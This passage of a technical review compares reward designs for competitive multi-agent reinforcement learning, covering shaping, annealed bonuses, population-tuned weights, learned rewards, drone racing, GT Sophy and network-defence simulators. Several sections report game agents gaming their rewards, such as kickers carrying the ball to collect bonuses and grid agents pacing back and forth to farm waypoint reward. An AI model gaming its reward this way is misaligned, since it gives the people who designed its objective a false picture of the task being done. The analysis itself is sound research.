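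Such a truce can arise when losses count more than wins. Suppose a fight between equals gives the winner 1 and the loser −1, so each side averages 0. If losses count double, each side averages (1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5, and both do better by not fighting. Penalizing actions has a similar effect, because both sides avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

Subtracting the opponent's reward, as OpenAI did, would give the winner 3 and the loser −3, so the fight would again be worth 0 on average. But this would also remove the dislike of losses that the students wanted to study.

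Wang and Soatto's explanation is that Hedgemony already rewards caution, so the extra terms counted it twice. Poor training may also have contributed. The modified rewards discouraged exploration, and the agents never improved steadily enough for their ratings to be very informative. The training method was also fragile, and an earlier version had collapsed partway through, before the students added a penalty for straying too far from a saved copy of the policy. They left comparisons of the agents' behaviour under different rewards to future work, so we don't know how easily an opponent willing to fight would beat the passive agents.

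### Generals.io: too aggressive without intermediate rewards

In the browser game Generals.io, the agent without intermediate rewards was easier to exploit. Each player starts on a grid with one base, called the general, and sees only the area around their own territory. Land and castles produce soldiers, and a player wins by capturing the enemy general.

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained an agent to imitate strong human players and then improved it through self-play. When rewarded only for winning, the agent soon spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking. Experienced players could fend it off by defending well.

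They then added potential-based shaping. The potential compared the agent's land, army and castles with the enemy's, weighted 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. It used the logarithm of each ratio, so going from equal land to twice the enemy's earned as much as going from twice to four times. The shaped agent took fewer unnecessary risks and built up its position first, and it won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped one.

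If the final potential is zero, this kind of shaping doesn't change the equilibria. So the first agent was probably too aggressive because its training had settled on a strategy that worked against similar opponents, not because of the reward for winning. Shaping probably helped training find a better strategy.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) supports this explanation. Its agent learned from only a reward for winning or losing, with no human games to imitate and no older versions to play against. An untrained agent hardly ever captures a distant general by accident, so training began with the two generals 2 to 6 cells apart. The distance increased in stages to between 17 and 28 cells as the agent learned to beat an opponent that moved at random. The agent could thus win often enough to learn without points for anything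 else.

After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the public site. It also won 22 of 23 games against the 2025 agent, losing only one because of a connection failure. These results don't show that the win-only reward was better, because the new agent also had a different network and far more training.

A separate experiment changed only the reward, with four training runs for each version. After 24 hours, the shaped agents led by an average of 150 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 70% of games. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to 90 points, or a win rate of about 63%, and the best win-only agent was rated higher than two of the four shaped ones. The agent on the public site had trained on roughly ten times as much play as these agents. Straka and colleagues expect the advantage of shaping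 to shrink further with more training, but they did not run the comparison long enough to test this.

These ratings come from games between the trained agents, so they don't measure exploitability. The best evidence about exploitability comes from 256 games between the 2026 agent and Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as its best player ever. Mithraaaa won 67 of them, or 26%, so this player doesn't seem to have found a weakness that was easy to exploit repeatedly.

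## Simulated wrestlers and capture the flag: bonuses that fade or are tuned by results

Goodfriend reduced RAISocketAI's shaped reward to zero during training, but he had no agent with a constant bonus to compare it with. OpenAI had made that comparison several years earlier in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), which trained pairs of humanoids or four-legged "ants" to compete in a physics simulator. In Sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of a round ring. In Kick and Defend, a kicker tries to get a ball past a defender and into a goal. Agents also raced each other in opposite directions and played a game in which one blocks the other's way.

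The winner generally received 1,000 and the loser −1,000. An untrained body can't walk, so in most of these games it would almost never win by chance. Bansal and colleagues therefore rewarded basic movement at first and later removed those rewards.

### A bonus that fades to zero

Reducing a bonus gradually in this way is called annealing. If sₜ is the bonus at step t and R is the reward for the result, the agent receives

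α sₜ at every step, plus (1 − α)R at the end of the game

At the start of training α is 1, so only the bonus counts. Then α falls linearly to 0, after which only the result counts. The decline took 500 rounds in most of the games and 1,000 in Kick and Defend, usually 10 to 15% of the whole run. Each round used about 410,000 steps of play, so even on the shorter schedule the agents had about 205 million steps to learn to stand and move.

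Bansal and colleagues took the bonuses from earlier work on walking and did not tune them. In Sumo, a humanoid received 5 for every step it was upright and lost 5 for every step it was not. It also lost reward for being far from the centre of the ring, for effort and for hard impacts. A kicker gained reward for standing and moving forward and lost reward for its distance from the ball and the ball's distance from the goal.

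A few choices outside the formula also matter. A draw in Sumo penalized both agents 1,000, the same as a defeat, so they had no reason to settle into a truce like the one Wang and Soatto saw in Hedgemony. The defender in Kick and Defend kept two bonuses of 500 throughout training, one for touching the ball and one for still standing at the end, but it received them only if it won by stopping the goal.

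### What happened when the bonus stayed

For comparison, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents on the sum of the bonus and the result throughout training. This sum is twice the reward that the annealed agents had halfway through the fade, and doubling a reward doesn't change which behavior is best. They played the two kinds of agent against each other at various stages of training, 800 games at a time. The annealed agents won by a clear margin in both Sumo and Kick and Defend.

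The agents with permanent bonuses learned to collect them. In Sumo they stood up and moved towards the centre of the ring. The defenders stayed on their feet but didn't defend, and the kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Defenders trained with bonuses that faded stopped these kickers easily.

By the published numbers, a humanoid with a permanent bonus for standing would have had little reason to wrestle. The bonus was 5 per step and the discount factor was 0.995, so standing forever is worth 5 / 0.005 = 1,000, the same as winning. Suppose that neither agent has attacked, the time limit is 500 steps away, and the smaller penalties are negligible. Standing still until the draw is then worth about 837. A fight that ends the game at once is better only if the agent's chance of winning is at least 92%. Without the bonus, waiting for the draw is worth about −82, and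 the agent should fight if its chance is better than 46%.

So the permanent bonus gave the agents an incentive to avoid fighting. It presumably gave their training partners the same incentive, so the agents would rarely have met an aggressive opponent, as in the guard-or-farm game. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

Bansal and colleagues also say that the bonus was crucial for learning, because agents without it couldn't find the reward for winning. They don't report win rates for agents that never had a bonus, so this claim has weaker support than the comparison with permanent bonuses.

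The agents could still stand after they stopped being rewarded for it. In one test, the researchers pushed a Sumo agent with simulated wind, which it had never encountered in training. At the weakest force, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of 500, while an agent trained only to walk lasted 179. Staying upright is part of winning at Sumo, so rewarding the match result alone was enough to maintain the skill.

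In a more recent robot version of Sumo, *HARL-A* (2025) changes the reward in stages. Four-legged robots first learn to walk with the help of shaping rewards, then to push a block out of the ring, and finally compete for a reward based on which team leaves the ring.

### Annealing does not widen the range of opponents

Once the bonus reaches zero, the agents are playing the original game, and the bonus no longer affects its equilibria. Training may still not reach one of them, because the agents begin the last phase with habits they learned from the bonus. An agent that has given up attacking could rediscover it in the guard-or-farm game by trying the other option once, but it may never do so in a game where a successful attack takes hundreds of coordinated steps.

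The choice of training opponents affects how well an agent plays, even if the bonus has left no bad habits. Bansal and colleagues tested this in Sumo by training agents against the latest version of themselves, two ranges of recent versions, or their whole history. Humanoids that trained against versions from the most recent half of their training won 63% of their games against the other three groups, while those that trained only against the latest version won 25%. Ants did best when they trained against versions from their whole history.

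Long training also made agents specialise in beating the opponents they knew. They did less well against agents from another run, even one that differed only in its random starting point. Training three policies together, each against the others and their past versions, produced clearly better humanoids than training one alone, but made little difference for the ants. RAISocketAI had the same problem with CoacAI after its shaped reward had gone. Other researchers later trained adversaries that beat agents from Bansal and colleagues' project whose movement bonuses had faded long before.

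### Letting match results choose the rewards

With annealing, the designer still has to choose the bonuses and decide when to remove them. DeepMind tried keeping the bonuses and letting match results determine their size. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki et al., 2018) trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a map that changes every game. A player makes a capture by taking the flag from the enemy base and bringing it home while their own flag is in place. Players can tag opponents, and a tagged player drops the flag and is sent back to their own base. The team with more captures wins.

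The game registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Each agent had its own table of weights that turned these events into rewards. The researchers chose whether each event counted for or against the agent and started its weight at a random size between 0.1 and 10. They then trained a population of 30 agents as follows:

1. The program picks an agent and three others, favouring those of similar strength, and divides them into two teams at random.
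2. The agents play. Each one turns the events into rewards using its own weights, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn more of that reward.
3. The result of the match updates the agents' Elo ratings.
4. From time to time, the program compares an agent with another from the population. If the ratings show a large enough gap (the threshold was a 70% chance of winning), the weaker agent is overwritten with a copy of the stronger one's policy, reward weights and training settings.
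5. Each copied weight has a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down. The new agent then plays 1,000 games before it can change again.

Steps 1 and 2 form an inner loop, in which an agent with weights w learns a policy that maximises the expected value of

w(ρ₀) + γw(ρ₁) + γ²w(ρ₂) + …

where ρₜ is the event at step t. Steps 3 to 5 form an outer loop, which looks for the weights that give the agent's team the highest chance of winning. An agent that collects a lot of its own reward but loses will eventually be replaced.

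The outer loop also makes up for the agents' very short horizon. The agents acted 15 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a horizon of less than seven seconds. A win one minute away would keep about 0.01% of its value. The outer loop counts a win in full however late it comes, so it can favour weights that lead agents to take actions that help them win minutes later.

The method still relies on human judgement about which events to reward and which to penalise. Changing a weight by 20% can't turn a penalty into a reward, so an agent could make the penalty for being tagged very small but could never learn that being tagged was sometimes worth a reward.

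### Removing the tuned rewards

An agent that played against itself and received a reward only for the final result learned nothing. An agent trained the same way, but with fixed rewards taken from Quake's points system, did learn, but levelled off below strong human players. The first agent's failure is weak evidence against win-only rewards in general, because if it used the same discount factor as the others, then at the start of a 4,500-step game, a win at the end was worth less than a billionth of a billionth of its full value.

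The effect of tuning the weights is clearest in a comparison between two populations that differed only in their rewards. One used Quake's fixed points, and the other started with random weights and tuned them. Jaderberg and colleagues tested how many flags a pair of agents could collect when there were no opponents on the map:

| Training partners | Rewards | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | Fixed | 9 |
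| Population | Fixed | 14 |
| Population | Tuned | 23 |
| Population, with a more elaborate memory | Tuned | 37 |

Tuning raised the score from 14 flags to 23, but this test measures navigation and teamwork, not defence or resistance to an adversary. The full agent, in the last row, also played much better than humans in ordinary games, partly because of its reflexes. It hit 80% of its targets, compared with 48% for the humans. When the researchers lowered its accuracy to a similar level, it still won more often than the humans did.

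The weights changed sensibly during training. At first, agents received a large reward for picking up the enemy flag. That reward later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the enemy capture a flag both doubled. Late in training, agents spent more time defending their base. Quake's points system has no penalty for an enemy capture, so an agent using it would have had less reason to defend.

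The new weights may not have caused the better play. Copying transfers a whole agent, so weights can spread through the population because they happen to belong to an agent with a good policy.

### Where tuning can get stuck

Jaderberg and colleagues list two weaknesses of the outer loop: it is greedy, and the population tends to lose its variety. A version of the guard-or-farm game shows how these could combine. Suppose every agent starts with a farming bonus of 0.6 and has learned to farm and never guard. An agent would win 90% of its games by attacking, but it has a reason to attack only if its own bonus is below 0.4. One 20% cut lowers the bonus to 0.48, so the agent still farms and wins no more often than before. It starts attacking and winning only after a second cut, to 0.384. Match results would then spread the lower bonus quickly, but the population has to reach it by luck because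 the first cut gives no advantage.

This happens at once if some agents start with a small bonus. Giving the agents different weights therefore has an advantage over ordinary self-play, where both sides pursue the same bonus. Copying gradually removes that advantage by making the agents more alike.

The outer loop also measures success only against the population. Jaderberg and colleagues looked for weaknesses from outside it by asking two professional games testers to play as a team against a fixed pair of agents. On a single complicated map that the agents had never trained on, the testers won consistently after six hours of practice. They studied the routes the agents usually took, drew maps and talked to coordinate captures that avoided those routes. When the map changed every game, as it had in training, the testers found no reliable strategy and won 25% of games, even after twelve hours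 of practice.

None of the 13 rewards depended on the route an agent took, so the testers were probably exploiting predictable movement rather than a misplaced bonus. In training, no opponent had hours to study the agents on one map.

### How the weights and horizons changed in simulated football

Capture the flag used one discount factor for every reward. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, let match results tune the discount factors as well. They trained teams of two simple bodies to play football in a physics simulator, in games that ended with the first goal or after 45 seconds. Each of the 32 agents in the population had weights for four rewards: scoring, conceding, moving the ball towards the enemy goal and moving towards the ball. In the most elaborate version, each reward also had its own discount factor. With weights αⱼ and discount factors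 γⱼ, the agent maximised the expected value of

Σⱼ αⱼ (rⱼ,₀ + γⱼrⱼ,₁ + γⱼ²rⱼ,₂ + …)

An agent could therefore give weight to goals far in the future but to its own running only in the short term. Goodfriend later used separate discount factors in the same way for RAISocketAI, but chose them by hand.

Of the two movement rewards, the one for running towards the ball is easier to abuse. It never turns negative, so an agent can run past the ball, turn round and collect the reward again. The cruder bonus in the lava grid has the same flaw. The reward for moving the ball turns negative when the ball rolls away from the enemy goal. Apart from discounting and throw-ins, it adds up to the ball's net progress towards that goal, much like a potential-based reward.

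The importance of this reward fell quickly during training. Its discount factor also fell once the agents had learned to move, so they valued it only over a short horizon. The horizons for scoring, conceding and moving the ball all grew longer. The penalty for conceding first shrank towards zero and then grew again late in training, so the agents learned to attack before they learned to defend.

Their play changed along with the rewards. Early on, both teammates chased the ball as fast as they could. Later they spread out, and passes of more than 10 metres became as common as interceptions over that distance, although none of the rewards was for passing. In a prepared situation with a teammate free on one side, an agent always tried to dribble early in training but later tried to pass.

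In this study, movement rewards made agents start beating a random opponent much sooner. Every agent with movement rewards also had evolving weights, so the study doesn't show how fixed weights would have done.

In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), extra rewards meant to encourage teamwork made humanoid players worse overall, and the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly on average. The tuning process seemed to work poorly with the larger number of reward weights, possibly because the population had only 16 agents.

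### A good rating inside the population

The football agents also showed that a rating from familiar opponents can be misleading. For their main test, Liu and colleagues used three strong teams from earlier training runs, which beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B did so in 71.1% of its games against C, and C in 65.3% against A. But Elo ratings would have predicted that B beats A 62% of the time.

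The agents with separate discount factors and a memory in both parts of their network had the highest Elo rating in a tournament among the newly trained teams. They also learned faster than similar agents with a shared discount factor. But the agents with the shared discount factor eventually did better against the three outside teams. Liu and colleagues concluded that the population had been less varied than the outside teams.

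The outer loop in this study used Elo ratings from games within the population to decide which agents to copy. It could therefore favour weights that work well against the current population but poorly against other opponents. The three outside teams were fixed opponents and were not trained to find the new agents' weaknesses.

### Learning the rewards by ranking games

Tuning by results needs a large population and a list of events to weigh. Potential-based shaping needs neither, but somebody has to design the potential. In *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, Kliem and Dasgupta (2023) designed one by hand for a one-on-one game of capture the flag between simulated boats. Their player learned faster and scored more than without shaping, but they tested it against opponents of only two skill levels.

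Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, propose a method that learns the intermediate rewards automatically. It alternates between two phases:

1. The agents play and learn from the current version of the learned reward, which completely replaces the original one. The program stores short stretches of their play.
2. The program draws pairs of these stretches and checks which one earned more of the original reward. It then adjusts a neural network so that the better stretch also gets the higher total of learned reward.

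The original reward may arrive only occasionally, but the network assigns a reward to every action, so the agents get feedback at each step.

Abboud and Gal prove that the learned reward leaves the equilibria unchanged under two strict conditions. First, for every agent and any fixed policies of the others, the learned reward must rank all possible games in the same order as the original reward. Second, the current state and the agents' actions must fully determine what happens next. When the other policies are fixed, each agent is then choosing among games whose outcomes are certain, so a reward with the same ranking leads to the same best choices. Each agent's best responses therefore stay the same, and so do the equilibria.

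A learned reward that ranks outcomes in the same order as the original can still lead to different choices when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the original reward is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and the learned reward differs only in giving 0.7 for a draw. An agent must choose between a certain draw and a 60% chance of winning, with a loss otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.6 under both rewards, so the agent should gamble under the original reward but take the draw under the learned one.

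This matters in games against an opponent, because good play often has to be unpredictable. In the guard-or-farm game, the agent guards half the time at equilibrium, and its opponent can't predict when. The proof assumes that the other agents' actions are fully determined by their policies and what they have seen, so it doesn't cover random play. The guarantee for potential-based shaping does cover it, because this shaping preserves the differences between returns as well as their order.

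In practice, ARMS also meets the condition only approximately. The network learns from examples and can rank some games wrongly. It compares stretches of 16 steps, not whole games, so a move whose benefit comes later may look bad.

### More reward, but few goals reached

Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on groups of agents finding their way around a grid with obstacles. Each agent has a destination and gets a new one when it arrives. The original reward was 0.01 for each step onto a waypoint along its route, with nothing extra for arriving. To make this reward rarer, the researchers held it back and paid it out every 20 steps. The table gives the total original reward for one of the two learning algorithms they used:

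| Agents on the grid | No shaping | Potential-based shaping | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

The advantage over no shaping grew when rewards came every 30 steps and disappeared when they came at every step, as one would expect. But the agents in the table rarely reached their destinations. With 16 agents, the whole group arrived about once in every two games of 256 steps. According to Abboud and Gal, agents could collect reward by moving back and forth, stepping onto a waypoint half the time. The learned reward was then trained on more and more of this behaviour.

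Making the agents explore more raised the number of destinations reached per game to about eight for the group of 16 and about 30, or roughly one per agent, for the group of 32. The agents trained with ARMS also collided less than the others on maps they had not seen before. Abboud and Gal say these agents completed more tasks too, but give arrival figures only for ARMS.

The back-and-forth movement came from a flaw in the original reward, so better ranking would not have prevented it. If walking in place earns as much as travelling to a destination, a learned reward that perfectly preserves the ranking will also give them equal scores. A reward for winning would avoid this flaw, but Abboud and Gal have not tested ARMS in a game with an opponent, so the effect of ARMS on exploitability is unknown.

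## Drone racing and network defence: rewarding only the outcome

Racing drones also follow waypoints, in the form of gates that they have to fly through. The usual way to train one is to let it fly alone and reward it for getting closer to the next gate. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, compared this with rewarding race results. They trained four drones in simulation, so that they could vary the reward and the opponent separately:

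| | Trains alone | Trains against an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed reward | Progress towards the next gate | Progress and overtaking |
| Outcome reward | Passing gates and completing laps | Passing gates and completing laps first |

The progress reward is positive when the drone approaches the next gate and negative when it moves away. The outcome reward doesn't depend on how the drone flies between gates. It gives 5 or 10 for each gate and 50 for completing a lap first, so it isn't quite a win-only reward. But a drone has to pass the gates to finish the race, so the gate rewards conflict with winning much less than rewards for gold do in Dota.

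### Flying alone

The drones flew on a figure-of-eight track and a more complex one, each with and without obstacles. The table shows how often the two drones that had trained alone completed three laps in 50 attempts, and their average lap times:

| Track | Progress reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 100%, 4.76 s | 100%, 5.29 s |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | 0% | 98%, 5.72 s |
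| Complex | 98%, 5.68 s | 94%, 6.42 s |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | 0%, 10.08 s |

On clear tracks, the progress reward produced faster drones. With obstacles, these drones never completed a lap, while the drone rewarded only for the outcome completed a few, even on the complex track. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute this to the progress reward, because getting round an obstacle can mean moving away from the gate.

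This explains why the drones had trouble learning, but it doesn't show that going round is a bad choice. Suppose the drone loses 1 for each metre it moves away from the gate and gains 1 for each metre it moves closer. If it starts 3 metres away, backs off by 1 metre and then flies the remaining 4, it receives −1 + 4 = 3, the same as for flying straight there. The detour therefore loses the drone almost no reward, and it gives the drone access to the rewards for the following gates. But the drone has to lose some reward before it can discover this, and training apparently never got that far.

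### Racing each other

Each pair of drones then flew 50 simulated races on every track. The first to complete three laps won, and if both crashed, the race was a draw. The drone trained on the outcome reward with an opponent won 91% of its races on average. It beat the solo progress drone in all 50 races on the clear figure of eight and in 42 of 50 on the clear complex track, where the progress drone also flew well.

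Its worst results were 62% against the solo outcome drone and 66% against the drone rewarded for progress and overtaking, both on the clear figure of eight. Pasumarti and colleagues say that opponents there often flew into it or behaved in ways it had not met in training. These two results and the two against the solo progress drone average 78%. The tracks with obstacles, where most opponents couldn't finish a lap, therefore raise the 91% average a lot.

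With the outcome reward, training against an opponent produced a drone that could fly the complex track with obstacles, which the solo drone with the same kind of reward had failed to learn. Pasumarti and colleagues think competition led the drones to try a wider range of behaviour. An opponent didn't help with the detailed reward. The resulting drone often lost more races than the solo progress drone and still couldn't handle obstacles. The researchers suspect that the progress and overtaking rewards were hard to balance, so better weights might have narrowed the gap.

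Real drones also raced on the figure of eight, three times for each pair. The outcome drone that had trained with an opponent beat the solo progress drone. Their average win rates were still equal, because the outcome drone drew all three races against the drone rewarded for progress and overtaking, which lost consistently to the others. In those races, the outcome drone crashed twice while clearly ahead and once at the start, when both drones rushed for the central gate.

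Three races are too few to rank the drones, but the draws suggest that even a good drone may be exploitable. One opponent brought down a much better drone just by flying badly, so an adversary trained to cause crashes might do so regularly, though Pasumarti and colleagues didn't train one.

Other results with real drones favoured the outcome reward. The drone trained with it won two races and drew one against the solo progress drone on the complex track, and was the only one to complete the figure of eight with obstacles. Its average speed was also closer to its speed in simulation, with a difference of 0.43 metres per second compared with 0.76.

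### Blocking and risk-taking

The outcome drone learned to respond to its opponent. In simulation, it averaged 5.9 metres per second against a competitive rival but slowed to 5.3 if the rival had crashed. Its speed through the final gate dropped from 8.3 metres per second to 5.4. Once the rival was out, the drone could collect the remaining gate and lap rewards without hurrying, so extra speed would only have added risk.

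In one real race, the leading drone took a wide path into a gate and forced the drone behind it outward into the frame. Pasumarti and colleagues present this as blocking that nobody had specifically rewarded, but they looked for such tactics only in the drone trained on the outcome reward with an opponent. The drones trained alone had no one to block, but the one rewarded for progress and overtaking might have learned to block as well as overtake. The experiment therefore doesn't show that blocking or overtaking appears only with an outcome reward.

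### A passing bonus that cancels

An earlier racing agent, trained with a much more detailed reward function, had beaten some of the best human players. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, Sony's agent for the video game Gran Turismo Sport. In July 2021, four copies of the agent lost to a team of four top Japanese drivers by 86 points to 70. After Sony improved its training, the agent won the rematch in October by 104 to 52.

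GT Sophy's main reward was for progress along the track. It received penalties for leaving the track, hitting walls and colliding with other cars, and on some tracks for letting its tyres slip. Rewarding progress alone was not enough to make it race, because if the car ahead was fast, the agent learned to follow it and earn a large reward without risking a collision by overtaking.

The obvious solution is a bonus for each car it overtakes. But with a fixed bonus, the agent could let a rival past and overtake it again, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles. Wurman and colleagues avoided this by rewarding changes in the gap between the cars. If d is how many metres the rival is ahead, with a negative number when it is behind, then each step earned an amount proportional to

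d − d′

where d′ is the gap after the step. Suppose GT Sophy starts 10 metres behind a rival and ends up 5 metres ahead. Taking each metre to be worth 1, it receives 10 − (−5) = 15. If the rival then gets back to 10 metres ahead, GT Sophy loses 15, and passing again only restores what it lost. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to defend its position. The bonus applied only to rivals no more than 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind.

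This is almost potential-based shaping, with −d as the potential, but the formula leaves out the discount factor. GT Sophy acted ten times a second with a discount factor of 0.9896, which gives a horizon of about 9.6 seconds. Because later rewards count for less, letting a rival past in order to overtake it later is slightly worse than doing nothing, and overtaking too early can be rewarded more than it should be.

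For example, if the agent gains 15 now and loses the place ten seconds later, the discounted total is 15 − 5.3 = 9.7. Waiting five seconds and then passing for good is worth only 8.9. Wurman and colleagues observed that GT Sophy took the first chance to pass on a straight, sometimes leaving its rival enough room to pass back. They describe this as weak strategy but don't test whether discounting contributed to it.

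Sony also switched the bonus off in two chicanes (tight sequences of bends) on the Sarthe track, so that the agent would not cut the corners to gain places. If this also removed the penalty for losing ground, GT Sophy could have let a rival past in a chicane and then received a reward for passing it on the next straight. Wurman and colleagues report no such behaviour, and slowing down would have reduced the agent's progress reward.

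The passing bonus helped. In test races where two teams shared 39 points, agents trained without it averaged 14.9 points, compared with 19.7 for the full version. But Wurman and colleagues didn't train an agent with a reward only for winning, so we don't know whether GT Sophy needed such a detailed reward.

Some of the penalties encouraged sportsmanship, which a reward for winning would not. Human stewards interpret racing's rules of sportsmanship case by case. When Sony tried to calculate who was to blame for each collision, the stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive, so it penalised GT Sophy for every collision, whoever caused it.

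It also needed varied opponents. If every rival in training keeps to the right on a straight, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human can block it by driving on the left. Sony therefore set up training situations in which simple controllers drove the other cars along chosen paths.

### Comparing rewards in network defence

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) tested more reward functions in two simulators where an agent defends a computer network.

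In Yawning Titan, an attacker spreads along a chain of 2 to 50 machines. The defender can scan the network or restore a machine, and in an extended version it can also place a decoy. MiniCAGE simulates a company network of 13 machines. The attacker must move from the users' machines through the enterprise machines to an important server, called the operational server, and disrupt it.

The study compared five reward functions. Papers call the first three sparse and the other two dense:

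| Reward function | Yawning Titan, each step | MiniCAGE, each step |
|---|---|---|
| Clean network | 1 if no machine is compromised | 1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the users' part of the network |
| Total loss | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Combined | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Per machine | −1 for each compromised machine | Not tested |
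| Detailed | −1 for each compromised machine, plus costs for the defender's actions | The simulator's standard reward |

Calling the clean-network reward "sparse" is a little misleading. Few states earn it, but the network starts clean, so the agent can receive it from the first step. When the attacker always moved first in Yawning Titan, the trained agents received it at all 100 steps of a game.

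### An independent score

Agents with different reward functions can't be compared by the reward they earn. Bates and colleagues therefore scored them all by the number of compromised machines, which they call the ground-truth score.

The ground-truth score also corrects an error in the simulators. Suppose two machines are compromised, the attacker takes a third, and the defender then restores one. A simulator that counts only at the end of the step records two. The ground-truth score uses the higher of the counts during and at the end of the step, so it records three. Lower scores are better, and the results are averages over all steps.

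The researchers trained agents 25 times for each setting and tested each one in 1,000 games of 100 steps. They used both deep Q-networks and PPO, the learning algorithm OpenAI had used for Dota. In Yawning Titan, they also varied whether the attacker or the defender moved first.

These are the average scores with PPO, using the extended version of Yawning Titan. The "worst 5%" columns measure risk by averaging the worst twentieth of results:

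| Reward function | Yawning Titan | Worst 5% | MiniCAGE | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Total loss | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Combined | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Per machine | 6.29 | 6.60 | – | – |
| Detailed | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, the clean-network and combined rewards did much better than the dense ones. The difference was clearest with 50 machines and the attacker moving first. The attacker makes an attempt on 90% of steps, so the best possible score is 0.9. All 25 agents trained on each of these two rewards reached it, but none of the agents trained on the dense rewards did. When the order of moves was random, every kind of agent struggled. Even with the combined reward, which still did best, an average of 18 of the 50 machines were compromised.

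Bates and colleagues warn that dense rewards can bias an agent towards poor solutions, but this doesn't explain why the per-machine reward did so badly. That reward is almost the negative of the ground-truth score, so an agent gains nothing from it by letting a machine be compromised. The agents must mainly have had trouble learning from the reward. Bates and colleagues tested whether the negative numbers were the cause by giving 1 for each clean machine instead, and the agents did about as badly.

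The total-loss reward has a different fault. It penalises the agent only when all 50 machines are compromised, so an attacker can control 49 of them without affecting the agent's reward. Once the agent has learned to avoid total loss, the reward also gives it nothing more to learn from.

### Fewer compromised machines, more disrupted servers

The results for MiniCAGE are less favourable to sparse rewards. The clean-network reward had the best average score, but it led the standard reward by only 0.12 of a machine, and the standard reward scored much better in the worst 5%. Bates and colleagues' general conclusion that sparse rewards produce lower-risk agents holds in Yawning Titan but, by their own measure, not in MiniCAGE.

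Agents trained on the standard reward let the attacker disrupt the operational server 0.03 times per game, compared with 0.28 for the clean-network reward and 2.56 for the combined one. The standard reward subtracts 10 for a disruption, while the ground-truth score counts every machine equally. The score is independent of the agents' rewards, but it only approximates what a defender wants.

The standard reward had drawbacks too. It subtracts 1 for restoring a machine, the same penalty as for leaving a user's machine compromised for ten steps. Agents trained on it made 57 of their 86 restorations per game on enterprise machines and only 16 on users' machines, although the attacker has to start from users' machines. Agents trained on the clean-network reward, which has no penalty for restoring, made only 66 restorations per game, 63 of them on users' machines. They kept the attacker further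 from the server most of the time, but their failures were more serious. Bates and colleagues suggest that better training settings might fix this.

The results for reliability are also mixed. In Yawning Titan, the dense rewards fluctuated more than 20 times as much as the sparse ones during training. But the researchers calculate this measure from the rewards themselves, and the dense rewards can be as low as −50 per step, so part of the difference may come from the larger numbers. Their other measure adjusts for scale and compares separate training runs. By that measure, the per-machine and clean-network rewards were equally consistent in Yawning Titan. In MiniCAGE, the standard reward was more consistent than either of the successful sparse ones.

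With deep Q-networks, the combined reward again had the best average score in Yawning Titan, 1.12 compared with 3.80 for the per-machine reward. But the per-machine reward did better when the defender always moved first, with 0.77 against 1.25. An earlier study, *Less is more?* (2025), also found that sparse rewards trained better defenders on networks of 2 to 50 machines, especially a reward for keeping the network clean.

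### Scripted attackers

The attackers in the 2026 study did not learn. The one in Yawning Titan followed a fixed strategy, attacking on 90% of steps and otherwise doing nothing. The one in MiniCAGE used some advance knowledge of the network to take the shortest route to the operational server. The worst 5% of results therefore show how agents did when unlucky against the same attacker, not how they would do against a better one.

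An agent that does well against a scripted attacker may also have learned a defence that works only against that script. MiniCAGE is a faster version of a simulator that researchers used for a competition. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) analysed the competition entries and found that the defenders' strategies varied with the attacker's.

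*The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) extended Yawning Titan so that attackers could learn as well as defenders. Defenders trained against learning attackers also did well against scripted attackers they hadn't faced in training. But training defenders to resist the worst possible attacker led to poorer policies.

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) uses a more systematic method called double oracle. Each side starts with a few strategies. The program trains a new defender to do as well as possible against the current mix of attackers, and a new attacker to do the same against the current mix of defenders. It adds each to its side's strategies and repeats. In large networks, the new defender and attacker are only approximate best responses to the mixes they trained against.

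Researchers could test the 2026 defenders with only part of this method, by training one attacker against a defender that learned from the clean-network reward and another against a defender that learned from the detailed reward. Bates and colleagues did not do this, so their study doesn't show which rewards make a defender harder to exploit.

### What an outcome reward costs

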